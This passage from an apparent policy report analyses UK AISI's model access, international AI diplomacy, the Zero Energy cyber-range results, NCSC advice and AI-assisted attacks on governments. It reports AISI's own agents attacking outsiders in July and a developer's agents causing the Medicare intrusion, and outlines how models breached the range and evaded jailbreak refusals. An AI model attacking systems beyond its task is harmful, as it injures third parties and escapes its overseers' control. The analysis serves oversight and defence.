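Britain has relied on voluntary agreements. In May a minister told the Commons that AISI was one of the few laboratories to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they released their models, according to Westminster Brief. Companies give AISI access because it finds flaws they want to fix, and AISI gets more help than an inspector might. But events in September showed that these agreements also need the consent of the US government, which did not sign them.

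The arrangement also makes AISI cautious in public. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained on 7 September that it had requested a meeting in July, and that AISI took almost two months to reply and then proposed a date when committee members were away. MPs can hardly judge whether voluntary access is working if they can't question AISI, which depends on it.

Parliament could instead make access compulsory, as Australia plans to do with independent evaluation. This would work against a company that preferred not to cooperate, but less well against restrictions imposed by the American government. If American law required a licence to show a model to foreigners and British law required a test by AISI, the company would have to break one law or the other, or stay out of Britain. A British law might also give companies a reason to release their best models in Britain last.

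The EU relies on access to its market to put pressure on AI companies, because few would give up so many customers. That pressure is strongest for products on general sale. Mythos 5.1 went only to US organisations, and a model that nobody sells in Europe largely escapes European rules, however dangerous it is. The AI Office also can't count on an early look, because it may not get a company's report until the day of release or later.

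In late April, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, proposed instead to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she said AISI's test of Mythos had made many countries keen to learn from it. She insisted that the plan did not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States, home to the five companies that control about 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI.

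Pooling would let these countries share scarce specialists, divide up the tests and check each other's results, but it would not by itself give any of them access to a model. The White House would find it harder to refuse four governments asking together than one, but it still could. France and Germany would also have to reconcile a partnership built on goodwill with their duties under EU law.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They think Inspect, AISI's free testing software, could become the industry standard. Several national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, already use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also propose research on *verification* (ways to check what a developer or a country claims about its AI) and on tracing which agent did what. They warn that taking on too much could overstretch AISI's staff.

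Their proposal is the most promising of these options for Britain, because it increases what Britain can offer in return for access and would still be useful if access ended. It can't replace testing before release. A British law would help if a company stopped cooperating, but where access depends on Washington, Britain needs an agreement with Washington. A written agreement limiting how long American agencies may keep a model to themselves would be worth more than October's unpublished understanding.

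### From the G7 to the G20

None of the year's larger diplomatic meetings produced such an agreement. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the Network's February list shortly before India hosted the fourth AI summit in the series that began at Bletchley. The list did not give any country the right to test a model.

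Trump and Lutnick attended the G7 leaders' meeting in France on 17 June. Five days earlier, the US government had cut off citizens of the other six countries from Fable and Mythos, and the worldwide restriction on Fable lasted another 13 days. In September, Canada's AI minister was still talking about setting up an AI safety organisation with the G7. Such a body could link most of the middle powers to the United States, which has the models, but only on terms that Washington accepts.

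At the United Nations in September, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, promoted AISI as a leader in AI safety and told business leaders that he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide regulation the same week. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, OpenAI and Anthropic urged the Security Council to have governments work together on the technology. Within days, a report appeared that the White House wanted both companies to withhold new models from Britain, a close ally.

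The United States and China announced their own AI dialogue that month, with a channel for reporting incidents. Washington opened this channel to its main rival while restricting its oldest partner's access to models. The two decisions are consistent because access would reveal a great deal about a model, while a warning that an agent has escaped reveals little and is useful to both sides.

Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and Burnham has said AI will be at the centre of its presidency. He describes Britain as an "honest broker" between countries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI can fill that role in technical matters because it belongs to neither AI superpower. China may be less convinced, since AISI works with British security agencies and gets its most important models with American permission.

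The G20 includes both superpowers, and its chair can set the agenda but can't bind the members. The group is therefore unlikely to agree on common capability thresholds, which a friendlier group of countries failed to agree on after Seoul. Rules for warning another country about an incident are more realistic. They would have helped Australia after the Medicare breach, and they would not require any country to share a model.

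## October–December 2026: Stronger results in cyber tests and the governments' response

After regaining access to American models, AISI tested the then unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, both solved it. When AISI published the results on 1 December, British ministers were already dealing with a cyberattack on a government department.

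### A network with no planted way in

Zero Energy simulates the Windows network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The network has separate account systems for the company's offices, administrators and researchers, so a stolen office login does not open the research files. Help Net Security lists other protections, including signed or encrypted internal traffic, security software on the machines and a dedicated computer for administrators' work.

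A model started on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. AISI told it to recover the password *hash* of the main administrator account in the research system and gave it no hints. Windows stores the hash, a scrambled code, in place of the password, and an intruder can often log in with the hash alone.

In earlier ranges, such as "The Last Ones", the designers built in a weak route for the model to find. They planted none in Zero Energy, so nobody knew beforehand whether it could be solved. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network was secure. The successes are more informative than usual because the models found routes that the people who built and reviewed the network had missed.

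To find them, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, using their knowledge of cryptography and the inner workings of Windows. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. AISI ran the whole test without internet access, a sensible precaution after its agents attacked outsiders in July.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
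| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended one more GPT-6 Astra run early.

Many press accounts give a much shorter time. The Jakarta Post reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) traces this figure to the model's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and is the better guide to what an attacker could expect. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) calls the simulated network weakly defended, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) uses that description for "The Last Ones" and contrasts it with the stronger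 controls in Zero Energy.

Even the median is fast and cheap by human intruders' standards. An attack that began at 6 p.m. would finish at about 9:30 the next morning, before many companies had looked at the night's alerts. The cost of $168 a run would hardly matter to a criminal group hoping for a ransom.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which shows that it is reliable on this network but is weaker evidence about others. In a separate evaluation, the testing company Irregular set GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 per cent at each level. Neither solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". The newer model is clearly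 better across different targets, but by less than the all-or-nothing scores on Zero Energy suggest.

### Is the result really a minimum?

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling," which is fair in that better elicitation might produce stronger results. But the results might have been weaker on the network AISI meant to build, because several features of the test made the task easier.

The most important problem was a mistake in the router's settings, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. They still had no login details, but in effect they started past the outer defences, a position security testers call *assumed compromise*. Testers often choose it deliberately because real intruders do get inside, but it means the test cannot show whether the models would have got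 in from outside. AISI plans to correct the error and test both starting positions in the next version.

AISI also had to switch off a group of Windows protections that did not work properly in the simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, makes it harder for an intruder who controls a machine to steal login secrets from its memory. The models were looking for such a secret, so its absence may have helped them. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

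The network's security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or shut out the intruder. A model that spends 15 hours experimenting on a live network will probably set off some alarms, and the test did not show whether it could finish before a competent team responded.

Other simplifications probably made the task harder. The fictional company had no employees to trick and no forgotten old servers, which are common ways into real organisations. It also ran everything on its own premises, while most companies now rely partly on cloud services for logins and security. The test could therefore be either easier or harder than attacking a real network.

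The models' own safeguards were also off. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still gets through, and outsiders cannot check how closely OpenAI's test requests resemble those of a persistent criminal. With the safeguards on, an attack through OpenAI's public service would be much harder than in AISI's test, but still possible.

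AISI believes the results support OpenAI's judgment that both models have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A government tester has thus checked a company's classification of its own models, which the voluntary Seoul commitments did not require, but the company still decides how to respond to the classification.

The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as seeing "no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down. The Zero Energy range could hardly provide such evidence, because two models already solve it every time. Testers can compare those models only by speed and cost, and a third model would get the same score whether it was better at hacking or only as good. AISI needs a harder range to detect a slowdown, and models solved the last one very quickly.

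### From a test result to advice

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). AISI had not measured how the models would perform against British organisations, so Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, had to judge this himself. The NCSC knows from its own work how secure those organisations are. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He concluded that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

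Haigh then estimated when attackers would have such models without restrictions. He took open-weight models to be four to six months behind the frontier and expected them to match the Astra models' cyber ability during 2027. Counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in mid-November, they would do so between mid-March and mid-May 2027. This forecast is uncertain because UK AISI measured the lag using models available up to February 2026, and warned that it did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that came afterwards. Even so, an organisation that needs a year to replace its old systems can't wait to find out. Haigh advised treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

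His practical recommendations are mostly old ones, as he acknowledged. The test supports some of them more directly than others:

| NCSC recommendation | What Zero Energy contributes |
|---|---|
| Take systems off the internet if they need not be there, and know who owns the rest | Little, because the router error let the models skip the outer machines |
| Fix vulnerabilities within hours | Some support, because a median attack by the newer model took less than a day |
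| Monitor constantly, and be able to isolate and recover systems | No direct evidence, because nobody defended the network |
| Use passkeys and protect administrators' accounts | A warning that protected accounts alone may not be enough |
| Take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them | No direct evidence, because the network had none |
| Keep tested backups and rehearse the response to an attack | No direct evidence, because the models only had to obtain a hash |

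The advice therefore rests mainly on what the NCSC has learned from real intrusions, and AISI's test was the reason to hurry. That seems the right use of the test, because an organisation that follows the advice will be better protected even if Zero Energy overstates what the models can do.

The advice is harder for small firms to follow. A bank can employ people to fix a flaw in the middle of the night, while a small manufacturer may depend on a contractor who visits once a week. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-assisted defence, and those with old technology and little money to become more attractive targets, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*. The government describes the problem as urgent, but the fund it announced in November to help small firms is only £2.4 million. It will give them 75 per cent off a new certificate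 under Cyber Essentials, the government's scheme for basic protections.

### The attacks on governments

O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC had already seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using agent software designed for authorised security tests against anything organisations had exposed to the internet. They broke into some systems and made some services unavailable. The flaws were not new, but the software let attackers exploit them faster, more persistently and at low cost.

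The attackers ran this software on cheap open models, or bought access to commercial ones through illegal resellers. Testing before release can do little about open models already in circulation or resellers who evade a company's customer identity checks, so governments might still have faced this autumn's attacks even with a perfect system for reviewing frontier models.

Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, since an automated attack by an agent can resemble one by an ordinary script. But the rise had already begun in two of those six months, so better reporting is unlikely to explain all of it.

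A story from the news agency AFP in The Jakarta Post named the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department as recent targets of separate AI-assisted attacks. The evidence differs from case to case.

The best-documented case is the British one, an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits. According to ABC Color's *Reino Unido reconoce la urgencia de reforzar la ciberseguridad* (2026), the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, spoke on 3 December about the attack and a review of every department's defences. ABC Color does not report her attributing the attack to AI. ITPro and Engadget attribute it to AI, but neither explains what the AI did. The department had taken some services offline as a precaution, including ones for state pensions and disability benefits, so the length of the shutdown does not show how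 successful the attackers were.

AFP's story mentions the attacks on Canada and the Commission in a single sentence and cites no official. It gives no date or method for them and doesn't describe what the attackers accessed. That is too little information to establish what part AI played or to treat the three attacks as a campaign.

The NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November, covers 337 incidents, most of which exploited familiar weaknesses. None of the attacks using AI that it described were of a new type. The findings differ from those of Zero Energy, where the models did original research, because the review covers what criminals and hostile states had already done, often with weaker tools, while AISI tested what they might be able to do next. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the NCSC has warned Britain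 to expect an AI-powered attack on essential services within that time, with China the state best placed to carry one out.

### Searching the government's own code

The same models can help defenders find flaws. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that British officials had already run two pilot schemes that used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. One reason for such work, according to DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (June 2026), is that tests in artificial environments offer only a limited understanding of how models perform in real ones.

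In one such search, a government exercise described by Intertek (2026), teams used frontier models for a month to scan the stored source code of nine government organisations. They did not simulate attacks on live networks. A scan like this can find a mistake in a program before anyone exploits it, but it cannot show whether other defences would have stopped an attacker from reaching it or whether staff would have noticed the attempt.

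The figure of 1,000 needs similar care because it counts a harmless flaw the same as one that exposes every pension record. ITPro's account does not give the flaws' severity, the number of false alarms or how many flaws an older scanning tool would have found. To know whether departments have become safer, the government would also need to measure the time from discovery to repair, because attackers can still use a known flaw until it is fixed.

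In one example from UK AISI, a frontier model discovered how an ordinary user of a cloud system could reach other users' work and data. The attack chained five steps and needed no action by the victims. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. At that price, a department could afford to search its important systems regularly, and would instead be limited by the number of people available to check and repair what the model finds.

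Ministers have committed larger sums to the country's defences. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* lists £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre to identify vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still before Parliament, would require operators of services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would toughen penalties for those that don't. It would also cover data centres.

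Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the plans announced in October because they placed no obligation on AI developers. Even a requirement to report near misses was only under consideration, and it might apply only to operators of essential services. Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion from OpenAI, so a reporting duty on the victim alone would have produced no report. A 24-hour rule for operators should help with ordinary attacks, where the victim is often the first to know, but incidents caused by a developer's own agents require a duty on the developer too.

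Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further on 30 November, telling a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could build new AI without human control. ITPro traces his remarks to AISI's research, including its finding that the length of cyber tasks models can complete is doubling ever faster. That trend is a good reason to strengthen cyber defences, but it is weaker evidence of models' ability to do AI research, which requires different skills. Burnham wants countries to agree during Britain's G20 presidency on a "Manchester Compact" under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks. He also offered other countries AISI's expertise.

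### Washington moves its testers closer to the president

On 29 September, before AISI published the Zero Energy results, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, Associated Press and Forbes reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

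On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force with a 120-day task. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and some of its officials reportedly moved to the White House.

There is a good case for bringing the testers closer to decision-makers, because a centre deep inside the Commerce Department, with no stated role in the June order, could find something alarming in a model and struggle to reach anyone able to act on it. Officials working in the White House would not need a special channel like the one the Federation of American Scientists had proposed.

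The risk is that testers will answer to people who want a particular result. CAISI's orders to promote American AI already gave readers a reason to doubt its DeepSeek evaluation, and a White House that wants to help or punish an American company would have an even stronger interest in the testers' conclusions. Staff who leave NIST may also lose some of the protection a technical agency offers against sudden political changes.

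Britain's experience suggests that where a testing body sits in government matters less than whether it is free to publish. AISI has been part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, since July. It has since published an embarrassing account of its own agents' behaviour and a cyber result that included the mistake in its router. Outsiders can therefore look for signs that ministers have influenced its conclusions. They can't do this for the American review of GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman told the public that the review had happened, and AISI reported what the model could do.

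On 16 October, CAISI joined the NSA and CISA in publishing practices for AI incidents, so the reorganisation has not ended CAISI's public guidance. It is too early to judge the rest, because the companies have until the end of December to hire their auditors, and the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days end on 1 February 2027 if they began with Clayton's appointment.
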